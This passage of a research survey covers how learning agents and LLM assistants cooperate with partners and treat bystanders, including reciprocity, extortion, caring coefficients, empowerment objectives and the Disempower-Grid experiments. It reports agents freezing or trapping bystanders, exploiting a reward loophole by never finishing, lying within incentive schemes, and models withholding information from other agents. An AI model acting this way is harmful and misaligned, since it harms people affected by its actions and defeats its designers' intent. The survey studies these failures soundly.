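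In five-agent Clean Up, this worked about as well as giving agents the true rewards, and it could lead to a fairer division of labor. The group with the highest return used the true rewards and collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. Agents that disliked unequal outcomes and judged others by their own rewards collected about 12 percent fewer apples, but they shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. But when each agent could see only the area around itself, cooperation among these agents collapsed. They judged others' prospects from views of unfamiliar parts of the map and reacted to inequalities that didn't exist.

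As the group grew, one version of the method also fell further behind agents that knew the true rewards. In this version, an agent adjusts its policy using the average of its estimates for all the others, so the effect on any one of them counts for less in a larger group.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use the same idea of putting oneself in the other's place, but let the agent turn against a partner that defects. The agent learns a Q-function, which estimates its own return for each combination of the two players' actions. It also learns to predict how the other player will respond to each of its actions. Write $\hat{a}_j$ for the predicted response to $a_i$. The cooperative version of the agent values an action at

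$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat{a}_j, a_i)$$

The second term is what the agent would earn if the two players swapped places and it made the other player's move. The parameter α sets how much this term counts. The defecting version subtracts the term instead of adding it.

In their prisoner's dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that α = 1 and the agent expects the other to defect in a single round. Cooperating is then worth 0 to the agent plus an estimated 4 to the other, for a total of 4, while defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates with a defector. The second term works like a weight on the other's reward, and the threshold for cooperating is again 1/3.

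This leaves the cooperative version open to exploitation. Morri and colleagues paired it with an agent trained by PPO, a common learning method, which had learned to defect when it played against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the PPO agent 3.7. In a Stag Hunt, they averaged 2.9 and 3.8. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The cooperative agent got 4.9 in this game and the PPO agent got 8.5.

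To prevent this, the agent keeps a running total of how much worse off the other player's actions leave it than a cooperative partner's would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. Morri and colleagues tested this both with policies trained in advance and with policies the agent learned while playing. The table gives the two players' combined reward.

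| Game | Two PPO agents | Trained in advance | Learned while playing | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The PPO agent learned to cooperate because defecting had come to give it a lower reward. An opponent that can't learn would not respond to punishment. If such an opponent always defected, and the punishing agent took two rounds to notice and then defected for eight, the punishing agent would get 0 in two of every ten rounds and 1 in the other eight, averaging 0.8. That is a little worse than always defecting, but much better than always cooperating.

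Switching was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a version of Clean Up with two agents on a grid of 20 squares. Pairs of PPO agents had a combined reward of 14. Replacing one of them with the cooperative version raised this to 18, while the switching version raised it to 16. These are averages of five runs with overlapping ranges, so the ranking of the three pairs is uncertain. But the switching agent fired its beam about twice as often as the cooperative one, and an agent that has just been hit can't clean the river. Poor coordination can lower the reward in this game, as selfishness can, and punishment doesn't help two agents coordinate.

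The method assumes that both players face the same kind of game. Morri and colleagues tested this assumption by giving the players different payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player got 7 for mutual cooperation and 9 for exploiting the other, while the other player kept the original 3 and 4. Pairs of cooperative agents still reached the best total. But both players ranked the four outcomes in the same order, so the test covers differences in the size of their payoffs but not in which outcomes they prefer.

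Even when both players rank the outcomes the same way, one can misjudge the other's rewards. Suppose that cooperating costs player 1 a reward of 1 and gives player 2 only 0.5, while cooperating costs player 2 just 0.1 and gives player 1 a reward of 3. Both players rank the outcomes as in any prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives a total of 2.4, but the total is 2.9 if only player 2 cooperates. Player 1 would miss this because it would assume that player 2 also gains 3 when its partner cooperates. The problem is worse if the players want different things. For example, someone who loves a tidy lawn might mow the neighbor's as a favor, even though the neighbor wanted a meadow.

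*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes a related test in Clean Up, where two of five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. The method still produced a more equal division than the true rewards did, but no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more.

Morri and colleagues limit their method to two players because each player then knows who defected and whom to punish. In a group of six, an agent whose reward falls because the river is dirty can't tell from the drop alone who stopped cleaning. If it defects in response, it also punishes the agents that kept cleaning.

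Reciprocity can also fail between two well-meaning agents. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studies agents that try to infer each other's intentions when actions sometimes go wrong. An accident causes only a temporary disturbance if the partner always plays tit-for-tat. But when both agents are inferring intentions, one may retaliate after an accident, the other may read the retaliation as hostility, and the pair can end up in lasting conflict. Morri and colleagues tested pairs of cooperative agents, but for the switching version they report only games against PPO agents, so their results don't show whether two switching agents would avoid this spiral.

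### Training with varied partners

An agent may also learn to cooperate even when its own reward includes no term for the other agent's, if its training partners are varied enough. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. The program had a randomly chosen probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves.

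Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with one another. Weis and colleagues explain the result by training the agents in stages:

1. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to the best response. Its neural network stayed the same throughout the game, and it adapted only because its input included the history of play. Researchers call this in-context learning.
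2. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation just attractive enough for the other to accept while taking most of the benefit.
3. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and each adapted to that pressure, so cooperation increased during the games. Further training then reinforced it.

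Extortion works because a player that always looks for the best response will accept a low payoff if the alternative is lower. In this version of the game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Suppose an extorter always defects after you defect, but cooperates 60 percent of the time after you cooperate. If you always cooperate, you average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than the 0 you would get by always defecting. The extorter averages 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

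In the full experiment, all these pressures act at once. The simple programs keep the agents adaptable, so other learners can influence them. Two further tests support this explanation. The agents learned to defect when Weis and colleagues told them who their partners were, so that they no longer had to infer it. They also defected when they trained only with another learner.

Varied partners don't always have this effect. Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish agent with bots that had different social value orientations, then tested it with held-out partners. In games like Stag Hunt and Chicken, the agent learned to adjust to its partner, which helped it with some of the held-out ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned one policy for every partner and did poorly with new ones. One likely reason this result differs from that of Weis and colleagues is that the bots had fixed policies,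 so the agent could never teach them to cooperate. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, half the games were against partners that were still learning.

The second stage also shows that an extorter that doesn't adapt can easily exploit an agent that adapts to whoever it meets. The result also depends on the learning method. Weis and colleagues mainly used a method in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and plans ahead. With A2C, a more standard method, agents in the mixed pool also learned to cooperate, but in the third stage some pairs later went back to defecting. All the experiments used a two-player prisoner's dilemma, so it isn't clear whether mutual pressure would work in a group, where one agent's concession might benefit everyone except the agent that pushed for it.

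### Incentives that adapt when rewards change

Agents can also reward or penalize one another for their behavior. Many such schemes use incentives of a fixed size, which stop working if the rewards in the environment grow. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) propose DRIVE, a scheme in which the incentive depends on the difference between the agents' rewards.

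An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor subtracts this from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. In the two-player case, the first agent adds the difference to its reward and the neighbor subtracts it from its own. Suppose two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its victim gets −3. After repeated exploitation, the victim's average is −3, so it sends back −3 − 0 = −3. The defector then learns from a reward of −3 and the victim from a reward of 0, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

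If every reward becomes ten times larger, the difference does too. An earlier scheme called MATE instead uses tokens of a fixed value. In this game, a token worth 1 is enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but if the rewards were ten times larger, the token would have to be worth 10.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in a harvesting game with twelve. During training, they gradually raised the rewards to five times their original size, shrank them to about 2 percent, increased them in steps or made them rise and fall. DRIVE kept the agents cooperating in all these cases, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. MATE usually did much worse when rewards changed. When rewards stayed the same, the two schemes performed similarly, though MATE did slightly better in the harvesting game.

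DRIVE depends on agents following the rules. A defector that never sends its reward to anyone receives no penalty. Altmann and colleagues argue that it also loses the benefits of the exchange, but in their two-player example the defector keeps the full payoff from defecting. A selfish agent that could choose whether to take part would therefore stay out. A neighbor can also gain by lying, because understating its average lowers the sender's reward and raises the neighbor's own.

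In larger groups, an agent counts only the most negative reply it receives, so the penalty for defecting doesn't shrink as the group grows. One honest victim can impose the penalty, but a single dishonest neighbor can also punish an agent that has done nothing wrong.

Even honest replies can distort learning when agents have different tasks. Suppose two agents cooperate fully, but the first receives a reward of 2 per step and the second receives 1 because the first agent's task yields more. If both send their rewards, the first learns from a reward of 0 and the second from a reward of 3. The scheme treats the first agent as an exploiter, although it has taken nothing from the second.

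## Experiments with simulated assistants and bystanders

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits its partner risks losing the partner's cooperation. Many of the people an assistant affects can't penalize it this way. If a nurse's robot parks in front of a patient's door, the patient's annoyance doesn't affect the robot's reward. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built on language models, calls such people non-users. They don't operate the assistant, but it may hold information about them, detect them with its sensors or act in ways that affect them.

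Researchers usually model this situation by training one agent and giving everyone else fixed behavior. The others therefore can't teach the trained agent to be considerate by retaliating. It treats them well only if doing so suits its own task or if its designers included them in its objective.

### Caring coefficients

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put the others into the objective directly. In their main version, the agent works alone until its episode ends, and other agents then use the environment as it left it. The agent doesn't need to know who will come. It has a set of possible value functions, each of which gives the return that someone could expect from a given final state, and a probability for each one. Its reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

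$$r'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the episode continues} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if the episode ends in } s' \end{cases}$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's own task and the sum is the others' expected future return. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' future count. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2$ plays the part of λ.

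The main test was in Craft-World, a gridworld with a toolshed and a factory. Two agents enter one after the other. Each has to collect wood, a hammer and the only key, make a box in the factory and leave, and each step lowers its return by 1. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent left with the key, so the second could never make its box. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, the first agent put the key back on its way out. With larger values, it also left the key near the entrance and carried spare materials to the factory for the second agent. The two agents' total return was highest at a middle value, because the larger favors added at least as many steps for the first agent as they saved the second.

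In another version, both agents are in the environment at once, and the trained agent receives a share $\alpha_2$ of the other's reward at every step. The other agent follows a fixed script.

| $\alpha_2$ | Trained agent's return | Other agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Keeping the key saves the trained agent one step but makes the other agent lose 90 points. Returning it is therefore worthwhile when $\alpha_2$ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. When $\alpha_2$ is above 1, the trained agent lets the other use the key first, which moves 8 points from the trained agent to the other and leaves the total unchanged. The loss of 90 is partly a design choice, since Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the other agent −100 for failing to finish. But in many everyday cases, too, a small effort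 by one person prevents a much larger loss for another, as when returning a borrowed ladder takes a minute and may save a colleague the afternoon.

When an agent affects several people, the result also depends on how it combines their returns. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the next player. An agent that maximizes the others' average return leaves the doll close to most of them. If only the worst case counts, the agent leaves the doll where the farthest player's walk is as short as possible. If the agent is penalized only for others' losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would put it farther from one of the players.

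Caring for one bystander can also harm another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from the earlier paper in which Alice has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. An agent that ignores Alice tramples the flowers, and an agent that weights her loss equally with its own goes around the garden. An agent that weights her loss 10 times as heavily as its own gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too. Keeping Bob out saves Alice 20 points, which the agent counts as 200 at a weight of 10, enough to justify the 50 it loses on the fence, but only as 20 at a weight of 1.

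### Agents that avoid finishing

The formula for the case where agents act one after the other has a loophole. The agent receives the reward term for the other agents only when its episode ends, so if their expected return is negative, it can avoid the penalty by never finishing.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 per step, γ is 0.9, and whoever comes next can expect a return of −25. With both coefficients at 1, finishing on the next step gives a value of −1 − 0.9 × 25 = −23.5, while wandering around forever gives −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The agent, though meant to be considerate, would therefore never leave, so nobody else could use the room.

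Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if γ is 1, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy always finishes eventually. Endless wandering then has a return of minus infinity, which is worse than any finite penalty. Their own experiments use γ = 1. The proof doesn't cover an agent that discounts the future or receives positive rewards while it works, and many trained agents do both. Giving the agent a share of the others' reward at every step removes the delay, but requires knowing those rewards as they occur.

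A more basic difficulty is obtaining the value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but leave the problem open. They also point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't necessarily mean equal concern.

### Swapping places with a cat

An agent could instead assume that others value what it values. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that does this by imagining itself in the other's position, much like the agents that judged their partners by their own rewards in social dilemmas. It keeps an ordinary estimate $Q$ of its own future return. It also learns an empathic estimate, which it uses to choose actions and trains toward the target

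$$\beta\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big) + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}',a')$$

where $\tilde{s}'$ is the next state with the two agents' positions exchanged. The parameter β is selfishness. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary deep Q-network, and at β = 0.5 it gives the imagined return about the same weight as its own, which roughly corresponds to λ = 1.

In the first test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps. If the two collide, their positions decide which one is harmed. A harmed cat leaves the room, while harm to the robot ends the episode. The more selfish robots hurt the cat more often and learned to survive faster, because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots took longer but eventually learned to survive while leaving the cat alone. The selfish robot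 gained from having the cat out of the way, though it earned no reward for hurting the cat. Aggression arose in the same way among the self-interested apple pickers in Gathering.

In the second test, a robot and a human, who again moves at random, share nine batteries. The first battery each of them picks up is worth 1 to them, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Fully selfish robots hoarded the batteries. The division was most equal at β = 0.5, and at β = 0.25 the robot got less than the human.

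Both tests suit the method because the robot and its neighbor share the same goals, whether avoiding injury or having batteries. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket shouldn't assume that a cat would enjoy doing the same. The method also overestimates the other's abilities, because it imagines the return the robot would earn in the human's place with the robot's own skill. As a result, the robot may leave batteries for someone who never collects them. The robot also needs to know where the other is even when it can't see them, and Bussmann and colleagues supplied that information directly.

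### Widening another agent's choices

Both approaches need some idea of what other people value. A third uses only the number of options they have. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent's reward depended on how many others could still start a task after it had finished. The agent had to return a mail room key. When the weight on this part of the reward, $\alpha_2$, was 1, it left the key in the nearest room, which only 40 percent of the others could enter. At 5 it chose a room open to 80 percent, and at 25 it walked to the common area, where everyone could reach the key.

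Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, made another agent's choice the helper's main objective. They measure the choice of a "leader" in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could reach within $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, which is high if many states are about equally likely.
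- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, a rough substitute that is easy to calculate.

A helper can be useful without knowing the leader's goal by giving the leader more options, since having more options helps with most goals. In one gridworld, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although they received no reward for the apple and didn't know that the leader wanted it.

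In another gridworld, the apple is at the end of a narrow corridor, and the leader can reach it without help. A helper with a long horizon stayed out of the way, but one with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance. A dead end offers few next moves, so the short-horizon measure scored the corridor as a bad place for the leader to be, even though the apple was there.

The measure worked better in larger games. In a foraging game where two agents have to pick apples together, a helper trained on immediate choice let the leader collect about as much as a helper that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained on choice protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changes only when a pursuer catches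 it or it leaves the playing area. The pursuers earn rewards by catching the leader, so protecting it reduced their rewards. The helpers' objective had no term for this loss. That hardly matters in tag, but the same objective would have helpers treat other agents the same way even if those agents were only trying to get past.

### From choice to empowerment

Having many possible futures isn't the same as controlling them. A bus passenger whose driver turns at random could end up almost anywhere, but nothing the passenger does affects where. Empowerment corrects for this by measuring how strongly an agent's own actions determine which states it reaches later. Yang and colleagues define it for person $i$ in state $s$ as

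$$E_i(s) = I(A^i;\, S_H \mid s)$$

where $A^i$ is the person's next $H$ actions, $S_H$ is the state after $H$ steps, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the state. Suppose someone in an open square is equally likely to step in any of four directions. Each step leads to a different square, so their one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, half of their attempts leave them where they are, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If they can't move, it is zero.

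The original definition of empowerment takes the maximum over all the ways the person could act. Assistants more often use "effective" empowerment, which is based on how the person actually behaves. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a method for training assistants to maximize effective empowerment without a model of what the human wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested an earlier empowerment-based method in their two gridworlds. The helper opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead, and at that setting it also blocked the corridor. The researchers suspect that the method's estimate of empowerment mixed the leader's with the helper's own.

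In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. While a programmer types predictable boilerplate, each keystroke has little influence on how the program turns out. The researchers therefore trained the assistant on code written by people, using another language model to judge how predictable each stretch was. The assistant learned to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer had a decision to make. When a language model played the programmer, its success rate on hard problems was on average 192 percent higher with this assistant than with a conventionally fine-tuned one. Human programmers also preferred the new assistant.

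All this work is about what an assistant does for one person. But a developer's coding assistant can also change shared infrastructure and break other people's work, and a score based only on that developer's empowerment wouldn't reflect that damage.

### Bystander disempowerment

Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to help one user and measured what happened to a bystander. They add up each person's empowerment over an episode, discounting later steps, and call the expected total $J$. If $\pi$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, the bystander's disempowerment is

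$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive, even if the bystander doesn't fail at anything. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few good meeting rooms, which leaves colleagues with less control over their week even if all their meetings still take place.

The paper's theorem concerns tradeoff actions, which raise the user's expected future empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would bring about. For example, an assistant might close off a narrow passage because doing so gives the user more room. The bystander ends up disempowered if the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and if the bystander loses more in total from these extra actions than it gains from the rest of the assistant's behavior.

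The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, since the total is negative if the losses exceed the gains. The proof relies only on the bystander's losses. The user's gain explains why an assistant would take such actions, but the theorem doesn't predict how often it will, so that has to be measured in experiments.

### Results in 400 layouts

For the experiments, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn 1 for reaching their own goal, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Both follow A*, a standard route-planning method. The program generated 400 random layouts on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability:

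- A push-only assistant occupies a square and can push boxes next to it.
- An embodied assistant can also pull them.
- A non-embodied assistant has no position and can move any box at any time.
- The most capable assistant can do that and also freeze the bystander for three steps whenever it likes.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants in these layouts, each with one of two objectives. Under empowerment maximization, the assistant's reward is the user's empowerment, and it doesn't know anyone's goal. Under goal inference, the assistant is rewarded for helping the user reach their current goal. Despite the name, the appendix describes this assistant as knowing the goal. Neither objective includes the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

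| Assistant | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push-only | 43% | 49% |
| Embodied | 56% | 61% |
| Non-embodied | 31% | 58% |
| Non-embodied, can freeze | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, and the two objectives differ significantly only for the two non-embodied assistants. More ability did not always lead to more harm, since under empowerment maximization the rate fell from 56 to 31 percent when the assistant no longer took up space and could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to happen to choose one that hurts the bystander.

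The paper's rates are the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with the random assistant, however small the loss. If an assistant's side effects were good as often as bad, the rate would be about 50 percent, so most of the figures between 43 and 61 percent are what one would expect from an assistant that sometimes helps the bystander and sometimes harms it. Where the rate was 27 or 31 percent, the bystander had at least as much empowerment as with the random assistant in most layouts. Only the 96 percent rate shows harm in nearly every layout.

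Yang and colleagues examined some of the worst layouts to see what caused the losses. One push-only assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. An embodied assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and waited in it. In a third layout, the bystander started stuck in a corner behind a box, and the non-embodied assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared there. The assistant that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

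These assistants were all neutral (λ = 0). They put no weight on the bystander, and the user gained nothing from the bystander's failures in themselves. Indifference was enough to leave someone in a corner, because freeing them would not have helped the user. It also led to freezing, which looks like open hostility. In the earlier example with the box, an indifferent agent had no reason to wedge the doorway shut because that took an extra step. When interference takes no extra steps and helps the user even slightly, an indifferent assistant can behave the same way as a hostile one.

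The power to freeze raised the rate to 96 percent for the goal-inference assistant but left it at 27 percent for the empowerment-maximizing assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's progress, and freezing removes that noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant's reward calculation already assumes that the bystander moves randomly, so it has less to gain from freezing the actual bystander.

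This fits the results, but Yang and colleagues don't test it separately. Even a bystander who is expected to move at random can make the user's position less predictable and so lower the user's empowerment. A direct test would put the bystander's real route planner into the calculation and check whether the assistant starts freezing people. If it does, the 27 percent figure comes more from a shortcut in the estimate than from empowerment as a goal.

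### What the rates depend on

Leaving a trapped bystander alone counts as a loss here only because the reference assistant acts at random and sometimes frees people by accident. In the freezing condition, a random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander now and then, which lowers the baseline. An assistant that froze people only occasionally could therefore still pass, which makes the 96 percent more striking and the 27 percent less reassuring.

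The layouts are random but biased toward situations where the assistant can harm the bystander. The generator starts the user in a tight spot, puts boxes around it and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's route. The user therefore needs help, while the bystander usually has a clear path that the assistant can only leave alone or obstruct. This is a sensible way to look for harm, but the rates don't estimate how often harm would occur in an ordinary home or office.

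The empowerment measure covers only the next three steps, while crossing the grid from corner to corner takes at least eight moves. If the assistant seals a passage on the far side, the bystander's score doesn't change until the bystander gets close. But a freeze lasts exactly three steps, so a bystander who has just been frozen has no influence within the period measured. The short horizon therefore gives freezing the worst possible score and can miss slower kinds of obstruction.

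The estimate is also cruder than the definition. The program tries each possible first move, lets everyone, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining steps, and checks how well the first move predicts the final position. The score reflects where the assistant has left the boxes, but not what its trained policy would do next. It would therefore understate the harm done by an assistant that always steps in front of the bystander at the last moment.

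A bystander who follows a route planner never learns from experience. A person who noticed that they froze whenever they came near the user would keep away. Their measured empowerment might then recover, but they would have given up part of the room. Someone with more leverage might retaliate by blocking the user, which would give the assistant a selfish reason to be considerate, as the learners in the repeated dilemmas had. The experiment leaves out both responses, so it can't show whether the harm would fade or bystanders would keep making way for the user.

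### Giving the bystander some weight

The simplest remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where a person had to pick up a key before their goal counted. In 106 of these, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. This rate is far higher than in the random layouts, so the results depend heavily on the layout.

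The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose significantly and the user's fell significantly. In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Someone who buys an assistant may not accept even a moderate loss of service to benefit strangers.

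The joint-empowerment experiment used only equal weights. In Craft-World, a weight of just over 1/90 was enough to get the key returned, which took one extra step. If most harm to bystanders can be avoided with as little loss to the user, a small weight might prevent much of it. It's unclear from the joint-empowerment results whether this is the case, because they don't separate harms by how much the user would lose if the assistant avoided them.

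A plain sum also allows a large gain for the user to outweigh a total loss for the bystander. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different way of adding up. They first measure each person's power, $I_h$, by how many possible goals the person could attain and how reliably. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of $k$ goals has log₂ $k$ bits. The group's score is then

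$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. Take ξ = 1 and compare a user with 4 bits and a bystander with none to a pair with 1 bit each. The sum favors the first case by 4 to 2. Heitzig and Potham's score is about −0.09 for the first case and 0 for the second, so the assistant would prefer that both people keep some choice. At this setting, no gain for one person can make up for taking another person's last bit when both start with one. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of fairness conditions and work through small examples, but they have not yet tested it in experiments.

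They count attainable goals because influence by itself can be worthless. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a person can have high empowerment and no chance of getting anything they want. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven unrelated switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so three steps allow 8³ = 512 different sequences of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure empowerment over the whole sequence, not only the final state, which gives log₂ 512 = 9 bits. Another robot disables the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals, which gives about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximizes this version of empowerment would therefore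 enable the switches and block the goals.

The same gap affects empowerment as a measure of harm. An office worker who can never book a room but can still adjust the lights, blinds and thermostat might show hardly any loss of empowerment. This matters less in Disempower-Grid, because the goals are squares on the grid and a person who can reach more squares can usually reach more goals. The bystanders' rewards rose under the joint objective, which suggests the empowerment they regained was useful to them.

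## Experiments with language models under different payoffs

In game experiments with language models, researchers usually describe the rules and payoffs in a prompt, the model writes its move, and the researchers include the score in the next prompt. The model can react to the score, but its weights don't change. How hard it pursues a payoff depends on its earlier training and on the rest of the prompt. By contrast, when a deep Q-network misses the ball in Pong, it receives a reward of −1, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network so that it misses less often.

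A prompt can therefore contain two conflicting objectives. For example, an agent might earn money only for its own tasks while the prompt asks it to maximize the whole group's revenue. Its weight on others is λ = 0 if it follows the payoff, but it treats the group's total as a common reward if it follows the instruction. An independent learner doesn't face this conflict because it learns only from its own reward.

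### Sharing information at no cost

Yadav and colleagues built this conflict into an experiment where helping costs nothing. Ten copies of the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with some of them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and earns \$10,000 for every task it submits. A public directory lists which agent holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks any number of times. It keeps a copy of anything it sends and earns nothing for sending it. Every agent is instructed in its prompt to maximize the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

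An agent that cares only about its own revenue has no reason to answer or ignore a request. The same is true of an agent that has reached its goal and has time left to move a box. The instruction gives the agent a reason to answer. The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Collecting the pieces takes one round and submitting takes another, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, because the agents accumulate pieces they can reuse in later tasks.

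Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 five times each. They also separated asking from answering by using a program for one or the other. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of 204.

| Model | Model asks and answers | Program asks | Program answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
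| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 completed far fewer tasks than the less capable o3-mini. Across the eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with the number of completed tasks, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

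Gemini-2.5-Flash readily shared information when a program requested it, but did badly when it had to make the requests itself. The opposite was true of o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which completed over 90 percent of the achievable tasks when a program answered their requests, but under 20 percent when they had to answer a program's requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withhold information even though they gain nothing by it.

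### Unwilling or overloaded?

The conclusion is least convincing for o3-mini. When it made its own requests, it answered 94.6 percent of them and completed half the achievable tasks. If o3-mini were disposed to withhold, it should have shared little in that setting too.

Several details suggest that o3-mini was overloaded rather than reluctant to help. When the program made the requests, the model still answered 76.5 percent of them. The program repeats unanswered requests every round, so if each had a 76.5 percent chance of an answer, even a task with all four pieces missing would have an 80 percent chance of being ready after two rounds. Refusals at that rate can't explain a fall to 17 percent unless the model kept refusing the same pieces. The model also submitted only 60.7 percent of the tasks for which it already had everything, down from 95.4 percent. Reluctance to help others doesn't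 explain this drop either, because submitting a finished task earns the agent \$10,000. The number of messages per completed task also rose from 4.4 to 23.3.

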